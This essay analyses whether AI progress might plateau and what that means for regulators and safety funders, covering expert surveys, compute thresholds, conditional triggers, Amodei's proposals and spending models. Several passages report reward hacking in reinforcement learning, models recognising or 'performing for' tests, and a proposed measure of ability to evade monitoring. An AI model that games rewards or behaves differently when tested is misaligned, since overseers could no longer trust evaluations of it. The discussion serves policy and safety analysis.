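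The experts also put the probability of extinction much higher, at 17% on average compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of being worried. Assuming a world without aligned AGI in 2070 raised the experts' estimates of extinction but lowered the superforecasters', possibly because the superforecasters took it to mean that there would be no AGI at all. News of a plateau could similarly move people's estimates in opposite directions.

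The same team summarised the study in a forum post, *Conditional Trees*, under the usernames Tegan, Jhrosenberg and others (2024). A reader, Will Aldred, asked why a warning from a harmful AI would raise the experts' estimates, when it might also push governments to act. One of the researchers replied that the sample was very small, and that in another study a group of concerned participants had expected deadlier warnings to lower the risk. Estimates like these therefore include a guess about how regulators will respond. That makes them awkward for a regulator to use, because the regulator is still deciding how to respond.

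The imaginary panel shows why this score doesn't measure value to a regulator. Under the study's formula, the panel's prediction would remove 19% of the regulator's uncertainty about a plateau when p = 0.5 and 16% when p = 0.875. But when the options are to act or wait, the panel is worth nothing at 0.5 and 4.375 at 0.875. The formula doesn't include options or losses, so its score doesn't show whether an answer would change a decision or only a belief.

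### What economists disagree about

An economics ministry might care less about extinction than about growth and jobs. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked how much these depend on the pace of AI. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average.

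Participants estimated the probabilities of three scenarios for AI ability in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as people are today. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

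They then forecast the American economy, overall and within each scenario. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025.

| Economists' median forecast | Slow scenario | Rapid scenario | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP), 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.5% | 59.3% | 61.0% |
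| Labour force participation, 2050 | 59.2% | 55.0% | 58.3% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |

Karger and colleagues estimate that the gap in participation between the slow and rapid scenarios in 2050 is about 10 million jobs. Growth in the rapid scenario reaches 3.5% by the late 2040s, which is less than the United States averaged between 1951 and 1973. The AI specialists expected 5.3%. Economists who expected modest effects most often explained that new technologies take decades to spread through an economy.

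Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' forecasts and divided the total variance into four parts to find out what the economists disagreed about. They had asked for ranges only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so they treated slow and moderate progress as one scenario.

| Source of variance in economists' forecasts for 2050 | GDP growth | Labour force participation |
|---|---|---|
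| Each economist's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome within a scenario | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Learning in advance whether AI progress would be rapid would remove, on average, only about 5% of the variance in growth and 4% of the variance in participation. Economists therefore disagreed far more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. The economist Cunningham had argued in 2025 that people disagree about the AI rather than the economics.

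Combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides the part of the disagreement about pace that matters most for a plateau. The middle half of economists gave the slow scenario probabilities from 17% to 60%. But the median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one, so a rough correction would shift only one or two percent of the variance for those years. Disagreement within scenarios accounted for 16%, so the main finding still holds.

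Other weaknesses are harder to correct for. Only 147 of the 4,866 invited experts completed the survey. The forms displayed historical data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards past values. Two people could also imagine different AI abilities within the same scenario, and the method would count this as disagreement about economics. Still, a separate panel in February 2026 supports the same conclusion. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, but forecast similar growth if it happened (3.0%, compared with 3.3% in the main survey).

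The survey does not cover a complete halt. Its slow scenario is the nearest to a plateau, because the best agents of December 2026 are already close to it in software, but it also includes robots that can unload dishwashers in some homes.

Information that removes only a small share of the variance can still change a decision. Suppose a finance ministry would change its budget if it expected growth above 3%. It expects 2.5% overall and 3.3% in the rapid scenario, so learning that progress will be rapid would change the budget, though it removes little of the variance. If the threshold were 4%, the budget would stay the same. Ministries may also care mostly about extreme outcomes. In the rapid scenario, the economists' pooled forecasts give roughly a one in seven chance that participation falls below 45% by 2050, and a government might need years to build an income-support system for that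 outcome.

The survey's questions about six policies came closest to a real decision. Economists estimated how each policy would affect growth and participation in 2030, both overall and with rapid progress. No median estimate changed sign between the two cases. By the median estimates, retraining displaced workers would raise participation in both cases, and a universal basic income would lower it in both. If participation were all that mattered, a government deciding whether to fund retraining would have no reason to pay for a forecast of AI progress first. But the survey did not cover how much each policy would cost society if it turned out to be unnecessary, and nobody can calculate what the forecast is worth without that number.

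## Deciding when and how to regulate

A regulator who can't tell whether AI progress will plateau can still sort possible rules by how much their value depends on the answer. Some rules reduce harm only if AI keeps improving, and often only if it improves in a particular way. Others deal with harm that existing systems can do, so they are worth having in either case.

### Rules that depend on further progress

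Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody knows that for certain before training ends. Developers do know roughly how much computation a training run will take, so laws use compute thresholds as a substitute. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a typical example, a bill from US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers to submit any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train for government testing before release.

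In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work. Advanced models must need large clusters of chips that governments can monitor, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Both conditions depend on how AI improves. If current methods have a ceiling, larger training runs cost more without adding danger, and the threshold imposes duties on developers of harmless models. If AI improves by means other than larger runs, dangerous models can stay below the threshold. A fixed threshold is therefore useful only if progress continues and comes mainly from more computing power.

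In January 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that new laws in several jurisdictions relied on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more advanced AI. That assumption was already doubtful, because companies were turning to reasoning, which uses computing power after training has finished and so doesn't count towards a training threshold.

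Reinforcement learning counts toward a compute threshold, but it can add a lot of ability for little computation. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that the relation between computation and ability differs between kinds of training. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and uses 1% as many for reinforcement learning. Increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold brings the total to only 9.9 × 10^25, so the model stays below a threshold of 10^26. Yet this kind of change can greatly increase ability, as the jump from GPT-4o to o1 showed.

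More efficient methods weaken the threshold too. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 two years from now at the slow end of that range, and about 3 × 10^22 at the fast end.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. The threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not have covered them. The bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

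A limit on training runs could use pretraining loss instead. In November, Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Such limits account for improvements in training efficiency, because a more efficient developer reaches them sooner. They would also restrict developers little if progress plateaued, since nobody would reach the next limit. They don't account for improvements from reinforcement learning, which leaves pretraining loss unchanged.

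Waiting periods between models have a similar advantage. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. If no such model appears, the rule never applies. The faster a company's models improve, the more the rule slows it down. Under a 90-day rule, a company that trains a much better model every six months would have to keep its newest one out of this research about half the time, compared with about an eighth of the time if it trained one every two years.

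The effect of a ban on superintelligence depends on whether current methods have a ceiling. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently ban systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that could dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). If current methods can't reach that level, the ban won't forbid anything people can build until someone finds a new paradigm. In practice, the burden would depend on how the banned systems are defined. Existing systems already beat people at many kinds of cognitive work and fail at others, so a court would have to decide how much of human cognition a system must match before the ban applies.

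### Rules that are useful either way

Incident reporting is the clearest example of a rule that doesn't need a forecast. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, argue that even perfectly designed safety policies would not prevent every serious harm, so authorities need to learn what goes wrong after models are in use. Even if AI stopped improving, businesses would keep finding new uses for it for years, and some of those uses would go wrong.

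Protecting model weights is worthwhile whether AI progress is fast or stops. A stolen copy works as well as the original. If progress is fast, the copy soon falls behind the best models, but the theft of each new model is more dangerous. If progress stops, the thief has one of the best models in the world for years. Good security also takes time to build, so a company couldn't put it in place in the week after a regulator noticed that its new model was dangerous. Anthropic, for example, has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

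The case for cyber and biological defences depends little on forecasts of AI progress because the threats already exist. The Government Office for Science expects that AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI's scientific abilities could cause significant harm even if AI doesn't improve dramatically. A hospital that patches its software is also safer from attackers who don't use AI.

Rules about particular uses apply to the models people already have. A hospital needs to know whether a diagnostic system works, regardless of what next year's models can do. *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026), an opinion piece in Colorado Politics, argues that federal law should focus on uses instead of the underlying technology, and should distinguish systems that draft emails from those that influence critical decisions in health care or defence.

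The forecast still affects how much to spend on these measures and how quickly. A regulator would want companies to report incidents under either forecast, but might want the reports within days if it expects rapid progress and accept quarterly reports if it expects a plateau.

### The case for acting before the answer is known

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most detailed case for acting early. The paper examines whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to, without assuming that they should do so now.

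The restraint Barnett describes would ban training runs above a set size and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. Governments would also track the production of new chips, restrict research that undermines the limit, and check on one another. This is feasible today because a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

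Regulation would be much harder after someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte, so anyone with access can copy them, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option and rates how hard each would be to undo.

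| How hard to undo | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | More efficient algorithms, new paradigms, release of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track, training across many small clusters, society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence, states refuse international inspection |

A plateau would stop only some of these processes. Companies would keep selling chips, and people would keep building AI into their work. If a new paradigm then ended the plateau, governments would face it with chips already widely dispersed. A plateau is therefore a poor reason to delay tracking chips, and it could be the easiest time to start.

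A rough estimate of the value of keeping the option to restrain AI is the chance that a government will one day want to use it, times the chance that the government loses it by doing nothing now, times the loss that restraint would prevent. If those are 10%, 30% and 100 units, the option is worth 3 units, and a chip registry that costs 2 would be worthwhile. If belief in a ceiling cut the first number to 5%, the option would be worth 1.5 units and the registry would no longer be worthwhile. The argument for acting early therefore depends on the forecast, but much less than a compute threshold does, and a cheap enough registry would be worth having unless a ceiling were nearly certain.

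Another argument concerns the time needed to prepare. In November 2024, amid news reports that scaling was failing, the Center for AI Policy, which wanted legislation, argued in *Slower Scaling Gives Us Barely Enough Time To Invent Safe AI* (2024) that slower progress would probably delay superintelligence from 2027 or 2028 to the mid-2030s, not prevent it. This estimate assumes that scaling keeps working, just more slowly, so the argument is a good reply to people who think a slowdown leaves nothing to do, but not to those who believe scaling will hit a ceiling.

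Governments are slow even when they want to act. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree. California's governor asked for a report on AI policy in September 2024, and experts published it in June 2025. In those nine months, the length of the software tasks AI can complete would have grown about sixfold at the recent doubling time of three and a half months, or more than doubled at METR's original estimate of seven months. The report only set out principles, so the legislature still had to write a law.

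Some people accept that early rules will be flawed but still think that lawsuits after the event can't replace them. When a chemical plant explodes, insurance and compensation funds can pay the victims. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* argues that nothing can compensate for a catastrophe on the scale AI companies describe to their own investors, so the law has to prevent it.

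### The case for waiting, and the replies

People who want to wait usually accept that AI needs some rules, but they worry that lawmakers will write today's guesses about the technology into law. The threshold of 10^26 operations supports their concern, because it was out of date within a few years of becoming popular. Colorado Politics argues that Congress will never write technical requirements fast enough to keep up with leading systems. It proposes that Congress set lasting principles and leave the tests to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said in September that AI legislation can't be rushed.

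Critics also worry about who can afford to comply with regulation. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that regulation lets companies with "armies of lawyers" write the rules and shut everyone else out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's support for regulation makes this suspicion reasonable, since a rule that Anthropic can easily afford might ruin a rival. Le Pogam also asks who will supervise the officials who can switch AI off.

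Bad rules can also last. A president can reverse executive policy within months, as happened in the United States in 2026, but repealing a statute takes another majority in Congress. Companies that have paid to comply may oppose repeal because the rule keeps newcomers out.

People who want to regulate AI now and people who want to wait can both find support in the California report. In it, Bommasani and colleagues write that the science of evaluating AI is immature and that policy should rest on evidence. They count predictions, simulations and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harms that have already happened. They also recommend policies that generate evidence, such as requiring companies to disclose more about their models. Drawing on the history of the internet, they warn that early choices shape a technology for a long time. Companies will make those choices if regulators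 do nothing, so waiting can have lasting effects too.

They propose to deal with outdated rules by making thresholds easy to change. They say lawmakers should state what a threshold is for and provide a way to update the number or replace the measure. A threshold that an agency can revise quickly is less likely to be out of date, but it gives more discretion to the officials Le Pogam distrusts.

The burden on small companies is easier to address. The Frontier Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, bases its requirements on revenue and resources, and Amodei's proposals would exempt smaller companies. This works well as long as only rich companies can build the most capable models. But if current methods have a ceiling and a start-up finds a method that surpasses it, the start-up might have a dangerous model before it has any revenue. People who believe in a ceiling should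 therefore worry more about such exemptions than people who expect today's leading companies to reach the same capabilities by scaling.

People who want to wait also have a good reply to Barnett. Two of the five nearly irreversible processes, more efficient algorithms and new paradigms, come from ordinary research, which a chip registry would not stop. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations to train, and an unmonitored cluster can manage 10^24. If the computation required falls threefold each year, the cluster could train such a model in a little over six years. If it falls sixtyfold each year, the cluster could do so in about 20 months. Barnett accepts that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require limits on research. Chip tracking imposes little burden, but at the faster rate it would not preserve the option of restraining AI for long, and limits on research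 would be far more burdensome.

The arguments for waiting are strongest against rules that contain a fixed technical number and weak against incident reporting and security requirements, which depend very little on assumptions about how AI will develop.

### Testing a rule against several futures

Policymakers can act without a forecast by stress-testing a rule against scenarios, as the Government Office for Science recommends. Its scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that a policy team can add its own. For the first set, in 2023, the office defined two extremes for each of five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes. It cut the 32 possible combinations to 13 coherent ones, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The 2026 set adds a sixth uncertainty by separating job losses from AI adoption.

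A regulator who expects AI progress to slow would learn most from comparing the scenarios "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". In both, AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks in 2030. In Slow Burn, few organisations adopt it, job losses stay within certain sectors, and security measures contain most of the harm. In Open Frontier, which focuses particularly on openly available models, adoption is much wider, many people lose their jobs, and security measures contain less of the harm. Waiting because progress was slowing would work well in Slow Burn but badly in Open Frontier, even though the forecast was right in both.

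The table applies the same test to five rules. For comparison, it also includes "Take-Off", the scenario in which AI surpasses experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The entries are judgements that a policy team could dispute.

| Rule | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Adds paperwork and prevents little harm | Misses harm from smaller open models | Misses dangerous models as training gets cheaper |
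| Waiting period between models | Rarely applies | Rarely applies | Gives people time to study each model, if someone enforces it |
| Incident reporting | Works, with few serious reports | Shows where harm is spreading | Works, but some reports may come too late |
| Security of model weights | Protects models that stay valuable for years | Doesn't help with models already published | Essential |
| Cyber and biological defences | Useful | Most needed, since nobody can recall an open model | Needed, but may not be enough |

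The fixed threshold does badly in all three scenarios, so a team could reject it without knowing which future is coming. The waiting period is harder to judge because it does nothing in two of them and a lot of good in the third. Whether it is worth passing depends on how likely a take-off is, and the scenarios come without probabilities. A stress test is good at finding rules that fail or work in every scenario, but the team still needs a forecast to judge the others. The team should also add a scenario in which progress halts completely, which the British set lacks, and a new paradigm arrives some years later.

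### Rules that wait for a signal

Another way to act without a forecast is to pass a rule now that takes effect only if a stated condition is met. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) recommends "if-then" triggers, in which the appearance of a certain ability or pattern of incidents automatically leads to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension. Xavier has not tested the scheme, but some AI developers already use something like it. In their safety frameworks, they name in advance the abilities that would be intolerable without enough safeguards, according to a technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One such ability is helping people with basic technical skills to make biological or chemical weapons. A developer can test for it by asking novices to carry out a simulation of the main steps, some with the model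 and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

Triggers also make it easier for people who disagree about AI progress to agree on a rule. Those who are sure that current methods will hit a ceiling below the trigger expect the rule never to take effect, so they should have little objection to passing it, while those who expect rapid progress get a rule that will be in place on time.

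The trigger must be set low enough to leave time to respond. Suppose a regulator wants new safeguards in place before AI can do a month-long software task, about 167 working hours, and needs a year to set them up. If the length of task AI can do doubles every three and a half months, it grows nearly elevenfold in that year, so the trigger should be about 15 hours. If it doubles every seven months, the trigger can be about 50 hours. AI may already have passed the 15-hour mark. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, which METR said was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks. With a trigger, the regulator doesn't need to know whether progress will stop, but still has to estimate how fast it is going.

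#### Choosing the measure

OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply, published on 4 December, show how easily a measure can go wrong. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The simplest is that it would stop the wrong models, since GPT-4.5 would have reached the limit before o3, which was more capable. Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

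Developers could also cheat. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) summarises Kaplan's argument that developers could change training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside for themselves. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so a regulator can compare the shapes of two companies' loss curves but not their heights.

Most seriously, Kaplan warns that a cap on pretraining alone might make AI less safe, because companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a model can learn to raise its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. It also finds less misbehaviour in its larger models. IT之家 reports automated misalignment scores, where lower is better, of 3.19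 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

These scores only weakly support the warning. They cover four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that the larger models may just be better at recognising a test. But the warning about a shift to reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the scores, because any company under a limit will look for gains that the limit doesn't cover. Lorica mentions another possibility that Anthropic raised, that laboratories would spend the time finding better ways to train. OpenAI's Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so Kaplan's criticism applies mainly to a version that used loss alone.

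Kaplan would add three measures: the finished model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A law that uses all three has to specify whether it applies when any one threshold is crossed or only when all of them are. Suppose each measure catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, independently of the others. A rule that requires only one catches 99% of dangerous models but also stops 27% of safe ones. A rule that requires all three stops almost no safe models but misses about half of the dangerous ones. Real measures overlap, so the difference between the two rules would be smaller.

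#### Who can see it

Outsiders can measure a released model's general ability, but they can't measure how much AI is speeding up research inside a company or test its unreleased models. *When AI builds itself* makes the same point about public benchmarks. Regulators could rely on what companies report, but thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone can design a risk report requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He says that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California law and keeps another that it treats as the real one.

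Embedded evaluators are meant to solve this. They work for an outside organisation but have access to a company's systems and staff, much like an employee. METR's study of Anthropic shows how much they can find out, but Anthropic's cuts to the published evidence show the arrangement's weakness. thezvi thinks the companies are acting in good faith but have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. A law could let evaluators show the full evidence to a regulator in confidence, which would protect the secrets without letting the company decide what the regulator sees.

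Even full access doesn't help if the model behaves differently during a test. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026) argues that oversight based on benchmarks fails because models "perform for the test", and that continuing inquiry would be better. Continuing inquiry is sensible for supervising a company, but a regulatory trigger needs a definite threshold. The best compromise is probably to let either a test score or an inspector's findings trigger the rule, so that a model that does suspiciously badly on a test doesn't automatically escape it.

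### Amodei's proposals

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposes five principles for American legislation. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out what each principle would require:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and report serious incidents.
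- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
- Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators, much as banks admit supervisors.
- A much more capable model may not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, except in safety work, and an agency can extend the wait.
- Regulators block models that cross certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

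The first three measures would be worth having whether or not progress stops, because they produce information about existing models. The last two have little effect unless models keep getting better. If progress stopped, the package would therefore impose little burden beyond inspections and paperwork, which makes it much more robust than a fixed compute threshold. Amodei also prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, so the rules would still work if ability came from reinforcement learning, better algorithms or a new paradigm, unless the new paradigm came from a company too small for the law to cover.

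The last principle is the weakest. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. The agency would need scales for safety and capability, and a rule for how much safety makes up for a given level of capability. There is no agreed scale for either. Until there is, the principle amounts to giving the agency discretion, and its effect will depend on who runs the agency.

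It still goes further than a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October. According to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, only a federal judge could stop a model under the draft, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries or over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. A trigger is mainly supposed to provide time to respond, and one that requires imminent danger leaves almost none. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. In November, by contrast, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

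Anthropic has adopted a shorter version of the waiting period, keeping each new frontier model out of research on more capable ones for 14 days. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company can check this, and that the company itself decides which work is exempt as safety research. Both objections would also apply to a law requiring a 90-day wait, unless embedded evaluators could see what the model was being used for.

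Casar thinks the proposals are too weak and that Congress should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Others fear that any American slowdown would give China the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on computing power or on automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Withholding finished models might not shrink the lead at all, because Chinese laboratories would have less to copy, but it also wouldn't slow the growth of AI's abilities.

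Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next model "very substantial", because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company could fall behind its American rivals if it waited 90 days alone, but a law that made them all wait would leave their relative positions much the same.

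## Dividing money and research effort for safety

A philanthropist who wants advanced AI to turn out well has to decide how fast to spend the money and what to spend it on. A limit on what current methods can achieve affects how fast to spend because it could delay AGI, and a funder who expects AGI in eight years can't save for as long as one who expects it in twenty. It affects what to fund more directly, because some safety research is about transformers and may be of little use for whatever replaces them.

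### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI safety. Each year the funder buys some research and some influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. Without influence and a few other complications, the model comes down to three equations:

M′ = rM − x

R′ = x^η

U = ∫ f(t)·Q(R(t)) dt

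The first equation gives the yearly change in the funder's money M, which earns interest at rate r and falls by the amount x that the funder spends. The second gives the yearly growth in the stock of research R. The third gives U, the chance that AGI goes well. For each date t, it multiplies the probability f(t) that AGI arrives then by the chance Q that the research done by that date is enough, and adds up the results. Q follows an S-shaped curve, so additional research raises Q most in the middle of the curve.

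Cook and Corlouer set η at 0.3 for research, so doubling a year's spending produces only 1.23 times as much research. Spending $100 million a year for two years therefore buys 62% more than spending $200 million in one, which favours a steady pace. Interest is a reason to wait, since money doubles in about eight and a half years at the 8.5% return they expect in the long run. But research that arrives after AGI is worth nothing, so the timeline to AGI limits how long it makes sense to wait.

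The table gives the average share of the money that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. It also shows how much the best schedule raises the chance of success compared with spending a constant 4% a year, half of it on research. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that AGI would have had a 25%, 10% or 4% chance of going well if it had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
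|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year, gain of 38% | 18% a year, gain of 18% | 15% a year, gain of 12% |
| Medium | 30% a year, gain of 39% | 12% a year, gain of 15% | 10% a year, gain of 12% |
| Hard | 35% a year, gain of 12% | 6–8% a year, gain of 6% | 5–9% a year, gain of 2% |

The last row contains ranges because *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* gives different rates in different passages. Its headline figure for the gain over the funders' existing pace is 15–50% in one version and 5–35% in the version on the forum LessWrong. The LessWrong range fits the table better, since it contains six of the nine gains and the other range contains only three.

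Cook and Corlouer estimate that funders were then spending at most 3% a year, which is below the recommended rate in every cell of the table. The exact rates deserve little trust, partly because the model has around 40 inputs and Cook spent as little as five minutes thinking about some of them. The estimate of available money was based on a $32 billion total, more than half of which belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after the paper came out. In the model, halving the starting money cuts the chance of success from 0.32 to 0.22. Cook and Corlouer think the biggest weakness is that the model barely accounts for research that other people would do anyway, which matters most if AGI is far off. The model also leaves out how other funders would respond, which a funder who controls only part of the money has to consider.

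A later addition to the paper draws nearly all the inputs at random instead of fixing them. The best constant spending rate is then 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan is about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These rates are the closest the paper comes to a robust policy, and they are not much higher than the 4% that the table uses as its poor alternative. The model therefore supports spending somewhat faster than funders did in 2022, but supports rates like 30% only for someone confident that AGI is near.

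### What an accurate timeline is worth

Cook then used the model to estimate how much a funder gains from having the right timeline. Cook compared the two timelines from the mixture, which have medians of 2027 ("scale is all you need") and 2039 ("we need more difficult insights"). For each, Cook found the best spending schedule and calculated how well it would do if the other timeline were correct. A schedule's score is its chance of success, with later successes counting for slightly less.

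| Schedule the funder follows | Short timeline is correct | Longer timeline is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the short timeline | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Best for the longer timeline | 0.178 | 0.172 |

A funder who firmly believes in the longer timeline and learns that the short one is correct can improve from 0.178 to 0.213, a gain of 20%. A funder who makes the opposite correction improves from 0.127 to 0.172, a gain of 35%. Cook's summary almost certainly swaps the labels, because it gives 40% for moving from the longer timeline to the short one and 20% for the reverse. The analysis further down is consistent with the table and shows the greatest gains for people who are wrongly sure of short timelines. A second version of the model, about building up a community instead of spending money, shows the same pattern, with gains of 18% for the first correction and 45% for the second.

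So in this model, wrongly expecting AGI soon is the worse mistake, probably because hurried spending buys little extra research and the influence it buys loses half its value in under three years. But Cook thinks the 20% is probably too low in practice. Funders were spending so slowly that anyone who became convinced of short timelines would still have found good projects to fund.

Given the values in the table, a funder choosing between only these two schedules would do better with the short one only if they gave the short timeline a probability above 56%. At even odds, the slower schedule has an expected value of 0.175, and learning which timeline is correct before choosing would raise this by 10%, to 0.1925. The real gain would be no larger, and probably smaller, because a schedule designed for even odds should do better than either of these.

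Cook found little or no gain from changing the probability of the short timeline by less than 10 percentage points, and very little from moving between 40% and 60%. This is to be expected, since small deviations from the best schedule do little harm. If the loss grows with the square of the error, an error of 10 points causes a hundredth of the loss from an error of 100 points, or about 0.35% instead of 35%. A funder should therefore pay for research on timelines only if it could change their estimate by a large amount.

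### Where money helps and where people do

Timelines also affect which kind of contribution does the most good. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The 2035 scenario allows for a brief slump after current methods reach their limits. For each scenario, it estimates leverage, meaning how much good an effort would do if that scenario came true, regardless of how likely the scenario is.

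| Contribution | Highest leverage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct work against AI takeover, by people who already know the field | 2027 | They can start today, and there is no time to train others |
| Money for work against AI takeover | Around 2035 | New organisations have time to grow, and funders may be able to hire AI researchers |
| Slow-growing projects, such as student outreach, backing junior politicians, or building a safety community in China | 2035 or 2045 | They take years to pay off |
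| Improving the future if there is no takeover, for example by preventing coups | 2045, tentatively | Takeover is less likely, so the work is more likely to matter |

A short timeline affects direct work and money differently because the field would run out of people before it ran out of funds. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. With eight more years, the community's resources would grow to two to six times their current size if they kept growing by 10–25% a year, as they have in the past.

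Preventing a takeover is also worth more if the future that follows is better. Forethought's two authors each estimated this by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes power, that no other catastrophe happens, that people with good enough values have a say, and that they avoid serious mistakes in working out and combining what they want. One author's products are 0.21 for 2027 and 0.27 for 2035, and the other's are 0.044 and 0.068. The authors disagree about the level by a factor of four or five, yet both find that the future is worth roughly 30–50% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Sudden progress makes it easier for a few people to seize power, which lowers the value of 2027. For 2045, the main problem is the greater influence of authoritarian governments. (The first author's printed value for 2045 is 0.14, but the four probabilities multiply to 0.16. This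 reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to 75%.)

If a funder thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one, a grant aimed at 2027 would have to cut the risk of takeover by 2.6 to 3.1 times as many percentage points as one aimed at 2035. However, the authors write that they might have ranked 2027 first if they had made the estimates on a different day. A funder should use the method with their own numbers.

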